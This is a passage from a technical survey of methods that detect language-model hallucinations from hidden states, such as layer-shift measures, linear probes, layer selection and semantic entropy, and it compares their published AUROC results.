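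The detector applies both measurements to hidden states and attention vectors and averages the results over the answer's tokens. It adds several summaries of the token probabilities, such as the model's lowest confidence in the answer and the average jump in confidence between neighbouring tokens. A two-layer neural network converts all these features into a score from 0 to 1. Dasgupta and colleagues trained it on 75% of most datasets, but only 10% of HaluEval, and tested it on the rest. Their labels came from BLEURT, a model that rates how closely an answer matches a reference.

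On Llama-2-7B, HalluShift's AUROC was 0.90 on TruthfulQA, 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.88 on both CoQA and TyDi QA, which test reading comprehension. HaloScope, a 2024 method that looks for a subspace of the hidden states that helps identify hallucinations, scored 0.79, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.94 respectively. HaloScope learns from unlabelled answers, so HalluShift's lead on three sets may partly come from training on labelled answers. On the older OPT-6.7B, HalluShift scored between 0.85 and 0.91. Its highest score, 0.99 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, is hard to judge because Dasgupta and colleagues ran no other method on that model.

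The shifts carry some signal. On TruthfulQA, the Wasserstein features alone reached 0.82, the cosine features alone 0.81, and the two together 0.85. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.90. The experiment did not test token probabilities alone, but a comparison on HaluEval gives some idea of how well they work. An earlier classifier that used only token probabilities was right on 95% of question-answering items and 98% of summaries, compared with 92% and 99% for HalluShift. HalluShift was clearly better only on dialogue, with 88% compared with 66%.

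### What drove the change

In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to estimate whether attention or the feed-forward network dominated each layer's change to a hidden state. They reason that attention moves information already in the text, while the feed-forward network supplies knowledge stored in the model's weights.

A simple ratio of the two contributions would mislead, because the feed-forward network receives attention's output and may only reinforce it. Their ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) instead checks whether a token's vector moved towards the tokens it attended to. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, the calculation first finds the update and its projection onto the vector of every token $j$ in the context:

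$$\Delta h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} - h_i^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad p_{i,j}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\Delta h_i^{(\ell)} \cdot h_j^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_j^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

A softmax turns the projections into a distribution. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this distribution and the token's attention averaged over all heads. DoLa uses the same divergence to compare layers. The calculation includes only the 20 tokens with the most attention. Suppose a token in an answer attends mostly to "Saudi" in the question. If the answer token's vector moves mostly in the direction of the vector for "Saudi", the score is low, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues take as a sign that attention drove the update. They attribute the update mainly to the feed-forward network when the vector moves in a different direction and the score is high. This attribution is indirect because the formula does not isolate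 that network's output.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the score was low in the first few layers, peaked around layers 10 to 15 and fell again after layer 21. The curve looked nearly the same on four datasets, so large differences between layers are part of normal processing. To find departures from this curve, the ICR Probe averages each layer's score over all tokens and feeds the averages to a small neural network. The network has fewer than 16,000 parameters and must be trained on labelled answers.

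Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the ICR Probe with SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probe, which reads hidden states from selected layers. They sampled 10,000 examples from each dataset, including the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, and used 80% for training. The table gives AUROC, with SAPLMA on the left of each arrow and the ICR Probe on the right.

| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
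|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.72 → 0.81 | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.77 → 0.73 |

The ICR Probe won ten of the twelve comparisons, and its average lead across all twelve was 2.5 points. Comparing the update with attention explains only part of its performance. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Gemma-2's attention weights with a uniform distribution, AUROC dropped by only 3 to 6 points and stayed at 0.77 or higher. With uniform weights, the score measures how concentrated the update's direction is and no longer depends on attention.

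They also applied the probe to single tokens. When asked about the area of a business district in the Philippines, the model answered "18.5 hectares", but the correct figure was 100 hectares. The probe gave "hectares" a 4% chance of being correct, although the unit was right, and gave the "8" a 99% chance. The score for the whole answer was more useful than these token scores would suggest, because the probe had learned from averages.

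### Two methods called DRIFT

Two unrelated papers from 2026 use the name DRIFT, and only one of the methods measures differences between layers.

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, suggest that middle layers contain signs of uncertainty which the last layers discard, because predicting the next token does not require them. The full title promises to detect "representational inconsistencies", but the detector reads one intermediate layer and computes no inconsistency between layers. A small transformer $g_\theta$ takes the hidden states at that layer and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly:

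$$p = g_\theta\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

The detector can use the question alone, before the model has written anything, so a system could send difficult questions to a stronger model. In that case it estimates the risk that the model will answer the question wrongly, so a right and a wrong answer to the same question would get the same score. Adding the hidden states of the answer improved AUROC on every model and dataset. In the table, the number to the left of each arrow is for the question alone, and the number to the right includes the answer. NQ-Open and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into Google, and MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects.

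| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.78 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.83 → 0.88 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.84 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.83 → 0.86 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.83 |

GPT-4o supplied the "correct" and "incorrect" labels for training. With the answer included and the best layer chosen for each case, the detector beat HaloScope and semantic entropy in ten of the twelve cases. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not compare it with another supervised probe such as SAPLMA.

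The other DRIFT, from Hussain and Kantarcioglu, does compare layers. It takes hidden states at 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of a model's depth and averages each over the answer's tokens. Four layers make six pairs. For a pair of layers $a$ and $b$, the method records

$$\phi_{ab} = \big[\, h^{(b)} - h^{(a)},\; \cos(h^{(a)}, h^{(b)}),\; \lVert h^{(b)} - h^{(a)} \rVert \,\big]$$

In Llama-3.3-70B, each hidden state has 8,192 entries, so the six pairs yield 49,164 numbers. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers takes a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate the probability that an answer is hallucinated.

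The whole difference vector keeps information that a cosine shift loses. In the earlier example, (5, 0) and (−1.4, 4.8) had the same cosine shift and the same distance from (3, 4). Their differences from (3, 4) are (2, −4) and (−4.4, 0.8), which a classifier can easily tell apart.

### What the differences add

A probe that reads several layers may beat a single-layer probe just because it has more data. To find out whether the differences themselves help, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a version of DRIFT that places the hidden states of three of its layers side by side and omits the subtraction. They ran both versions and SAPLMA, here a logistic regression on one layer's last token, on twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. The mean AUROCs were:

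| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT, with differences | 0.669 | 0.879 |
| DRIFT, hidden states side by side | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| SAPLMA, one layer | 0.706 | 0.879 |

Subtraction gave no advantage on HaluBench. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT scored lower than the version without subtraction for all twelve models, and lower than SAPLMA for eleven of them. None of the three methods worked on RAGTruth, where they scored 0.46 or 0.47 with Llama-3.3-70B.

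The mathematics of a linear probe makes this result unsurprising. If a probe assigns weights $w$ to a difference, it computes

$$w \cdot (h^{(b)} - h^{(a)}) = w \cdot h^{(b)} - w \cdot h^{(a)}$$

A probe given both hidden states can match a probe on their difference by learning the weights $w$ and $-w$. It can also use anything the two layers have in common, which subtraction removes. DRIFT's only new features are the cosine and the length, which did not produce a consistent gain.

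The absolute scores deserve some caution because Hussain and Kantarcioglu report two different scores for DRIFT on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.915 in their main results and 0.804 in a separate table on transfer between datasets. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison among the three probes as long as all three used the same set-up.

The ICR Probe's average lead of 2.5 points over SAPLMA is therefore the best published evidence that measuring change between layers helps. But the ICR Probe reads every layer, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test a probe that reads the same layers without computing updates, so some or all of the gain may come from the additional layers. Dasgupta and colleagues did not compare HalluShift with a supervised single-layer probe, so it is unknown whether measuring change helps there.

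### When false answers change less

A trained classifier can learn that a large change is a bad sign in one layer and a good sign in another. A score without training needs a direction fixed in advance, usually on the assumption that more change means more risk. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested this assumption with a simplified version of HalluShift, which they describe as a single cosine distance between the layers at 60% and 85% of the model's depth, without labels, token probabilities or a classifier.

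On Llama-3.3-70B, this distance had an AUROC of 0.52 on RAGTruth, 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.31 on HaluBench. These figures contradict the assumption, but they are not evidence against the trained HalluShift. On HaluBench, a small change was the better warning sign, and reversing the score would have given 0.69. On RAGTruth, the score was close to chance in either direction.

The words in an answer may be part of the reason. Predictions of names and dates tend to settle in later layers than predictions of function words, so a correct answer full of names could change more between layers than a short false one. Another result suggests that some errors are stable. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also measured how much hidden states varied across ten sampled answers to the same question. This detector scored only 0.27 on TruthfulQA because the false answers varied less than the correct ones, which they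 attribute to myths that the model repeats with confidence.

### Confused and stubborn errors

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In a confused hallucination, the model's internal state remains unstable across layers. In a stubborn one, the layers converge too early on a false answer. If a model alternates between Jeddah and Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia until its last layers and then writes "Jeddah", the hallucination would be confused. A model that has wrongly learned that Jeddah is the capital might settle on it halfway through its layers, much as another model settles on the correct answer, Riyadh.

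A score that measures only disagreement between layers cannot pick out a false answer on which the layers agree. Suppose the average cosine shift is 0.40 for a false answer on which the layers disagree, 0.03 for a false answer on which they agree, and 0.05 for a correct answer. A threshold of 0.2 flags only the first. A threshold low enough to flag the second would also flag the correct answer.

The overall AUROC then depends on the mix of errors. AUROC averages over pairs of one false and one correct answer, and every false answer in this simplified case is either confused or stubborn. If $s$ is the stubborn share, then

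$$A = (1 - s)\,A_{\text{confused}} + s\,A_{\text{stubborn}}$$

A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 on confused errors and 0.3 on stubborn ones would look useful on a dataset where 20% of errors are stubborn, with an overall AUROC of 0.78. If 80% were stubborn, the same detector would fall to 0.42, below chance. A high share of stubborn errors could therefore explain why the cosine distance failed on HaluBench, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not sort the errors in this way.

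A reversed score would miss the confused errors and falsely flag well-learned facts, because the model's answers about those facts can settle early too.

Mao and colleagues propose a detector, GHOST (Geometric Hidden-state Observation for Semantic Truthfulness), that mainly targets confused hallucinations and uses early convergence as a complementary signal. A non-linear classifier combines measurements of how hidden states move across layers with the model's output probabilities. Unlike a single threshold, it can flag both unusually large and unusually small changes. It can also learn to treat early convergence as suspicious only in combination with another feature.

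Mao and colleagues report that GHOST outperformed other methods with access to a model's internals on RAGTruth, HaluEval, PopQA and FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. They also report that it was competitive with text-only methods while using less than a tenth of the computation. On RAGTruth, other internal-state methods may be easy to outperform, since SAPLMA and the second DRIFT were at chance there. And because GHOST combines geometry with output probabilities, we can't tell from its overall accuracy how many stubborn errors it catches.

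Other research supports parts of this division. *Ghost Tracks* (unrelated to GHOST) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a small number of active components, to follow individual features through the layers. One feature tended to dominate in correct outputs, while several competing features remained active in hallucinations. The latter pattern resembles the confused kind, though the paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

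The outlook is worse for errors that resemble the stubborn kind. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations that have no basis in what the model has learned from those caused by misleading associations in its knowledge. The baseless ones formed distinct clusters among the hidden states, but the association-driven ones largely overlapped with correct answers, and standard detectors failed on them. The paper suggests that hidden states reflect whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. If so, single-layer probes face the same difficulty as measures of disagreement.

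These categories may not contain exactly the same answers. In *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues call an error overconfident when the model gives the same answer repeatedly. They train a classifier on hidden states to separate these errors from those of an unsure model. A wrong answer can recur in every sample yet form only in the last layers, which would make it overconfident by their rule but not stubborn in GHOST's sense. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their own detector can identify when a model lacks knowledge, but not systematic errors that the model learned from incorrect training data.

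## How well do classifiers trained on hidden states detect false answers?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state and estimates how likely the answer is to be false. When the test questions resemble the training questions, recent probes usually reach an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. The highest figures mostly come from tests where the model reads ready-made answers, and a probe trained on such answers can fail on those the model writes itself.

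### Building a probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, describe the usual procedure. The model answers a set of questions with known answers in its own words. The researcher marks each response as correct or wrong, using a text comparison or a second language model, and stores the response's hidden state at one chosen layer and token. The labels apply only to that model, because another model would get different questions wrong.

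The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds a constant $b$, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. For $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives the answer an 82% chance of being a hallucination. For $h = (0.5, 1)$, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and the chance is 27%.

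Training adjusts the classifier's weights to minimize the average loss, which is $-\log p$ for a hallucination and $-\log(1-p)$ for a correct answer. The 82% estimate gives a loss of 0.20 if the answer is a hallucination and 1.70 if it is correct. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so even this simple probe has 4,097 numbers to learn. It can fit a few hundred training answers perfectly by chance. Researchers therefore penalise large weights (L2 regularisation) and test the probe on questions that were not in its training data.

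Some researchers use a paired set-up, in which the dataset supplies a true and a false answer to each question and the model reads them instead of writing its own. Half the examples are therefore false by design, and nobody has to judge whether free-text answers are correct.

### SAPLMA and the true-false sentences

SAPLMA, the probe that most later work uses for comparison, used sentences prepared in advance. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built most of their 6,084 sentences, covering five of the six topics, from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives a true sentence about its atomic number, and swapping in the number from another row makes the sentence false. For the sixth topic, general science, ChatGPT wrote facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

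Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a logistic regression. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic. With hidden states from the best layer of OPT-6.7B, its accuracy averaged 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ranged from about 61% on animals to 81% on cities and companies. The same network reached only 54% with sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model, which suggests that the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, also gave 54%.

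*Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that all of SAPLMA's training sentences were affirmative. It also reports a later criticism that the classifier had learned a feature correlated with truth in the training data but not in other data.

### The token that carries the answer

SAPLMA's sentences are short, but a chat model may surround a one-word answer with a paragraph. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for tokens that, if changed, would alter whether the answer is correct. They trained linear probes at different positions in the responses of four models to ten datasets, and compared the probes with scores based only on the models' output.

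| What the detector reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer (no probe) | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |

*AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on the left of each slash and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the right. Winobias tests common-sense reasoning.*

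Classifiers worked best on hidden states from the exact answer in all six cases, although for Llama on TriviaQA they scored only 0.02 higher there than at the last token of the response. In Mistral, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened during the response, peaked at the exact answer and rose again somewhat at the end.

Finding the exact answer automatically is difficult. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to locate it, which adds computation. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, propose an approximation that needs less computation, which is to read the last token of the response's first sentence. Models tend to answer early and then continue with unnecessary text. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began with "No" and ended by concluding that the answer was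 yes, so a probe at the last token would read a different answer from the one at the start. Reading at the end of the first sentence instead improved every detector they tried. The gain was larger for Llama than for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stops after one sentence.

The choice of token may matter less for other purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) probed twelve models and found consistent trends across the answer's final token, the token just before the exact answer and the exact answer's last token.

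A probe that reads the right token can still generalize poorly. When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other datasets, most scores were above 0.5, but they rarely beat the lowest logit in the exact answer, a measure that needs no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Some errors are also harder to detect from hidden states than others. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each TriviaQA question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained a separate probe to recognise each pattern from the hidden states. The probes were good at recognising questions on which a model gave more than ten different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90), but much worse at recognising those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time (0.59 to 0.67). These repeated errors resemble the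 stubborn hallucinations that measures of disagreement between layers also miss.

### Why the middle layers tend to win

Azaria and Mitchell expected the early layers to process low-level features of the text and the last layers mainly to predict the next token. Their results on OPT-6.7B fit this expectation. Average accuracy rose from 65% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 20, then fell to 69% at layer 24, 65% at layer 28 and 64% at the last layer.

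The best layer varies by model and is not always the exact middle one. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found it at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Using a different layer lowered their logistic regression's average score only modestly, from 0.952 at the best layer to 0.941 at the middle one and 0.918 at the last.

Wang, Cao and colleagues tried to find the best layer from the shape of the data, without training a probe at each one. Their criterion uses intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points really varies. Points on a crumpled sheet of paper have three coordinates but an intrinsic dimension of two. To estimate it, they take each answer's hidden state and divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is $d$, the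 ratio $\mu$ has the density

$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

In $d$ dimensions, a share $2^{-d}$ of the points therefore has a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. That is half the points in one dimension and about one in a thousand in ten, so the observed ratios of the two distances indicate the dimension.

Intrinsic dimension often peaked twice across the model's layers, once in the middle and again, usually higher, near the output. Wang, Cao and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, while the later one reflects the return of surface details that the model needs to choose its next word. Their rule, FEPoID, takes the first peak, skipping a peak only if the dimension then climbs steadily over the next seven layers and ends up higher.

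The FEPoID rule for choosing a layer worked, though its advantage on question answering was small. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 0.7253 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.7250 for picking the layer whose probe had the lowest validation loss. On Mistral-7B-Instruct the scores were 0.853 and 0.846. The rule helped more on summaries, raising AUROC from 0.59 to 0.61 on Llama and from 0.71 to 0.77 on Mistral. Computing the dimension of all 32 Llama layers took 10 seconds, while training a probe at each layer took 30.

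Its success is weak evidence for the explanation in terms of abstract meaning. Several other measures of the richness or compression of a layer's information also had plausible rationales, but they did not consistently pick good layers.

### Predicting an error before the answer exists

In Orgad and colleagues' tests, probes still reached 0.72 to 0.82 at the last token of the question, before the model had generated any of the answer. Such a probe estimates the risk of an error rather than judging a particular answer. The same is true of Bhatnagar and colleagues' DRIFT when it reads only the question.

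Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) try to strengthen this signal in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. A model's hidden states are used to predict the next token, so they may not clearly show the information a detector needs. PEP inserts a few extra vectors among the input's word embeddings that don't correspond to any word. These vectors are trained together with the probe, while the model stays frozen, to make the hidden states easier to classify. With a hidden size of 4,096, five such vectors and a linear probe have 24,577 trainable parameters in total.

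The main tests used the model's finished answers to TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe to the left of each arrow and that of PEP to the right.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.82 → 0.88 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 → 0.86 | 0.78 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 → 0.87 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.84 |

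Mrykhin and Malykh tested PEP before the model generated its answer. In eight of the nine cases, PEP still beat the ordinary probe applied to the finished answer.

PEP's lead over the ordinary probe may come partly from the ordinary probe's training, which used a standard software setting with a mild penalty on large weights. Lee and colleagues started from the same setting and raised a linear probe's average from 0.935 to 0.957 just by strengthening the penalty. A stronger penalty probably wouldn't fully explain PEP's largest gains, which are about 0.1.

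PEP also needs more compute than logistic regression. Training it for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA took about 85 minutes on a data-centre GPU, whereas fitting a logistic regression to stored hidden states takes seconds. PEP's extra vectors usually worked best at the beginning of the input, but there they change every later hidden state, so the detector would have to run in a separate pass to leave the model's normal answer unchanged. On a dataset it was not trained on, PEP scored between 0.52 and 0.63.

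### How much is there for a complex probe to find?

Lee and colleagues asked whether the signal has enough structure to justify complicated detectors. They used the paired set-up with three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets (TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues). For each of the nine combinations, they computed the average hidden state of the factual answers, $\mu_0$, and of the hallucinated ones, $\mu_1$. The difference $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the mean shift.

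Two dimensions are enough to see what a mean shift can and cannot do. Take these invented hidden states:

| Group | Hidden states | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (−2, −2), (0, 0), (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Hallucinated | (−1, −2), (1, 0), (3, 2) | (1, 0) |

The mean shift is (1, 0), so a detector based only on this shift uses only the first entry. It ranks six of the nine possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. The second entry can't separate the groups on its own, because both have the values −2, 0 and 2, but it contains the same noise as the first entry. Subtracting it from the first entry cancels that noise and leaves 0 for every correct answer and 1 for every hallucination, which gives an AUROC of 1.

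The real hidden states behaved in much the same way. These are averages over the nine combinations:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression with the mean shift removed | 0.499 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal, and they cite the drop to 0.499 as evidence that the shift is necessary. But removing $\delta$ would reduce a logistic regression probe to chance on any dataset, whatever else the hidden states contained. Both groups would then have the same average, and the weights with the lowest training loss would all be zero.

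The mean shift alone puts 17% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 5% for the full probe, so the remaining directions matter a good deal. They seem to contribute mostly by cancelling noise, as in the example. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that adjusts the mean shift for the way entries vary together within each group, reached an AUROC of 0.920 when Lee and colleagues used a version suited to many dimensions. The signal is also spread across many entries of the hidden state. The 200 most useful entries, about 5% of the total, recovered 98% of the full AUROC, but the top 20 changed from one training sample to the next.

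Direct comparisons give stronger evidence that a simple classifier is enough. A neural network that can draw curved boundaries scored within 0.002 of the penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations, and twelve more elaborate designs did no better. Lee and colleagues built those twelve themselves, each to test one idea, such as tracking changes across layers, so the result does not show that logistic regression beats published detectors.

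Lee and colleagues' comparison with published methods also needs careful interpretation. The ICR Probe had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84 in its designers' tests but averaged 0.578 in this one, and a score based on DoLa averaged 0.580. Lee and colleagues say that several of the methods were designed for answers that the model generates, and that their test does not cast doubt on the methods' original results.

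LayerMix, the paper's proposed method, makes use of the similar information that neighbouring layers carry. It scores every layer by cross-validation on the training data, fits a logistic regression at each of the best five, and averages the five probabilities. It reached 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer chosen with hindsight. LayerMix doesn't need that hindsight, and it takes about 35 seconds of computation.

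Aiersilan (2026) made a similar comparison on models compressed by quantisation, in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, here four, so a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters fits on an ordinary 8 GB graphics card. The paired set-up covered three such models and four datasets, including FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia.

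| Dataset | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.908–0.925 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.927–0.959 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.997–0.998 | 0.998 |
| Synthetic true-false statements | 0.998–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 |

*Lowest and highest AUROC among the three models, at each probe's best layer.*

The neural network's score never differed from the linear probe's by more than 0.01. Each dataset had only 400 items, with a fifth held out for testing, so a gap that small is well within the noise. The experiment can therefore rule out a large advantage for the neural network, but not a slight one. It also shows that the signal is still usable after four-bit compression.

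Aiersilan also ran sampling-based detectors, and none scored above 0.541. They could not have succeeded on this test, as Aiersilan acknowledges, because they sample answers to the question and do not use the supplied answer. A true and a false answer to the same question therefore get the same score, apart from random variation.

### Reading an answer and writing one

Both comparisons are limited because the model read answers instead of writing them. Lee and colleagues checked how much this matters in a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions and got 370 wrong. The best probe on ready-made answers to these questions had reached an AUROC of 0.943. When they used the mean shift computed on ready-made answers to classify the model's own, AUROC dropped to 0.477, slightly below chance. The directions that separated true from false answers in the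 two cases were almost at right angles to each other.

Probes did work on generated text when Orgad and colleagues, Mrykhin and Malykh, and Wang, Cao and colleagues trained and tested them on answers that models wrote themselves. A developer who wants to check a chatbot's answers should therefore train the probe on that chatbot's answers, and a score of 0.95 on a paired benchmark is a poor predictor of how well the probe will do on them.

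It is unclear whether simple probes suffice for generated text. According to Lee and colleagues, Liang and Wang (2025) found that neural networks were better than linear probes at judging single tokens in free text. PEP's gains also suggest that simple probes may not be enough, since changing the input made the hidden states easier to separate.

### Getting by with few labels

Labelling answers takes the most work in building a probe, especially when a person has to check each one. HaloScope avoids labelling by using structure in unlabelled answers. The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), a semi-supervised method, extends a small set of labels to unlabelled answers with optimal transport, which matches two collections of points with the smallest total distance between them.

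In Lee and colleagues' comparison, HaloScope averaged 0.606 and TSV 0.710, while supervised probes on the same hidden states exceeded 0.9. The gap probably overstates how much detection worsens without labels, because both methods were designed for generated answers. In HalluShift's tests on generated answers, HaloScope scored between 0.76 and 0.94.

A few hundred labels may be enough to avoid overfitting. With 200 or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first compressing the hidden state to the three directions that best separate the labelled groups, the first of which is the mean shift. A probe with three inputs can fit far less noise than one with 4,096. With about 500 or more labels, logistic regression on the full hidden state worked better.

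### Probes at work

A linear probe needs one multiplication per entry of a hidden state the model has already computed, so it can run on every token while the model writes. Azaria and Mitchell proposed in 2023 that when the probe flags a sentence, a system could mark it as doubtful or have the model replace it.

Obeso and colleagues (2025) worked on detecting names and other entities that a model may invent in an otherwise sound paragraph. According to Mrykhin and Malykh, Obeso's team used linear probes to judge entities in real time. The team also tried to improve detection by training LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights, with a penalty that kept the generated text close to the original model's.

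A detector that judges every entity needs a low false-positive rate. If a probe wrongly flags 5% of correct names, a response with 40 names, all correct, will get two false warnings on average.

Probes can also choose between answers. Orgad and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct generate 30 answers to each question and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy improved on all three tasks they tried. The gain was minimal on TriviaQA questions that the model mostly got right, but reached 30 to 40 points in some groups where it usually answered wrongly or gave inconsistent answers. Orgad and colleagues offer this as a way to study the model rather than to reduce errors, and using it in practice would require generating 30 answers to every question.

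Some researchers now use probes to measure what a model has learned. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces knowledge from training data to a model's behaviour, adapts SAPLMA to multiple-choice questions. It joins the question to each of the four options, uses the probe to score the hidden state at the final token, and counts the question as known if the correct option scores highest. This is easier than detection because the probe only has to rank four options and doesn't need a threshold that works across questions.

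## What does the spread of hidden states reveal about an answer?

When a model has learned a fact, it usually gives the same answer to a repeated question, perhaps in different words, but when it hasn't, its answers tend to differ. Several detectors therefore sample a number of answers and measure how much they vary, either in meaning or in the model's hidden states. Others need only one answer and measure how much the hidden states vary across its tokens, which is a different quantity and can lead to the opposite conclusion.

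### Counting meanings instead of wordings

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call an answer a "confabulation" if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model correctly names the target of the drug sotorasib in one run and gives a similar but wrong protein variant in another. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* links this behaviour to training that rewards a fluent answer more than an admission of ignorance.

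Counting different strings would overstate how arbitrary a model's answers are. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings but one answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling ten answers and grouping those with the same meaning. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. A language model or a smaller specialised model checks for entailment. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes sorting the answers in a single pass, in which each answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group.

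If $p_k$ is the probability of group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The simplest version sets $p_k$ to the share of samples in the group. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Saudi Arabia ten times, and it answers Riyadh six times, Jeddah three times and Mecca once. The entropy is then 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. This version needs only the sampled text, so it also works on closed models. Another version estimates $p_k$ from token probabilities and performs about equally well.

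The score applies to the question, so it would be the same whether the user saw "Riyadh" or "Jeddah".

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five datasets. Four contained factual questions, including BioASQ on the life sciences, and the fifth, SVAMP, contained maths word problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

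| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true after showing it alternatives | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings | 0.691 |
| Probe on the final hidden state | 0.687 |

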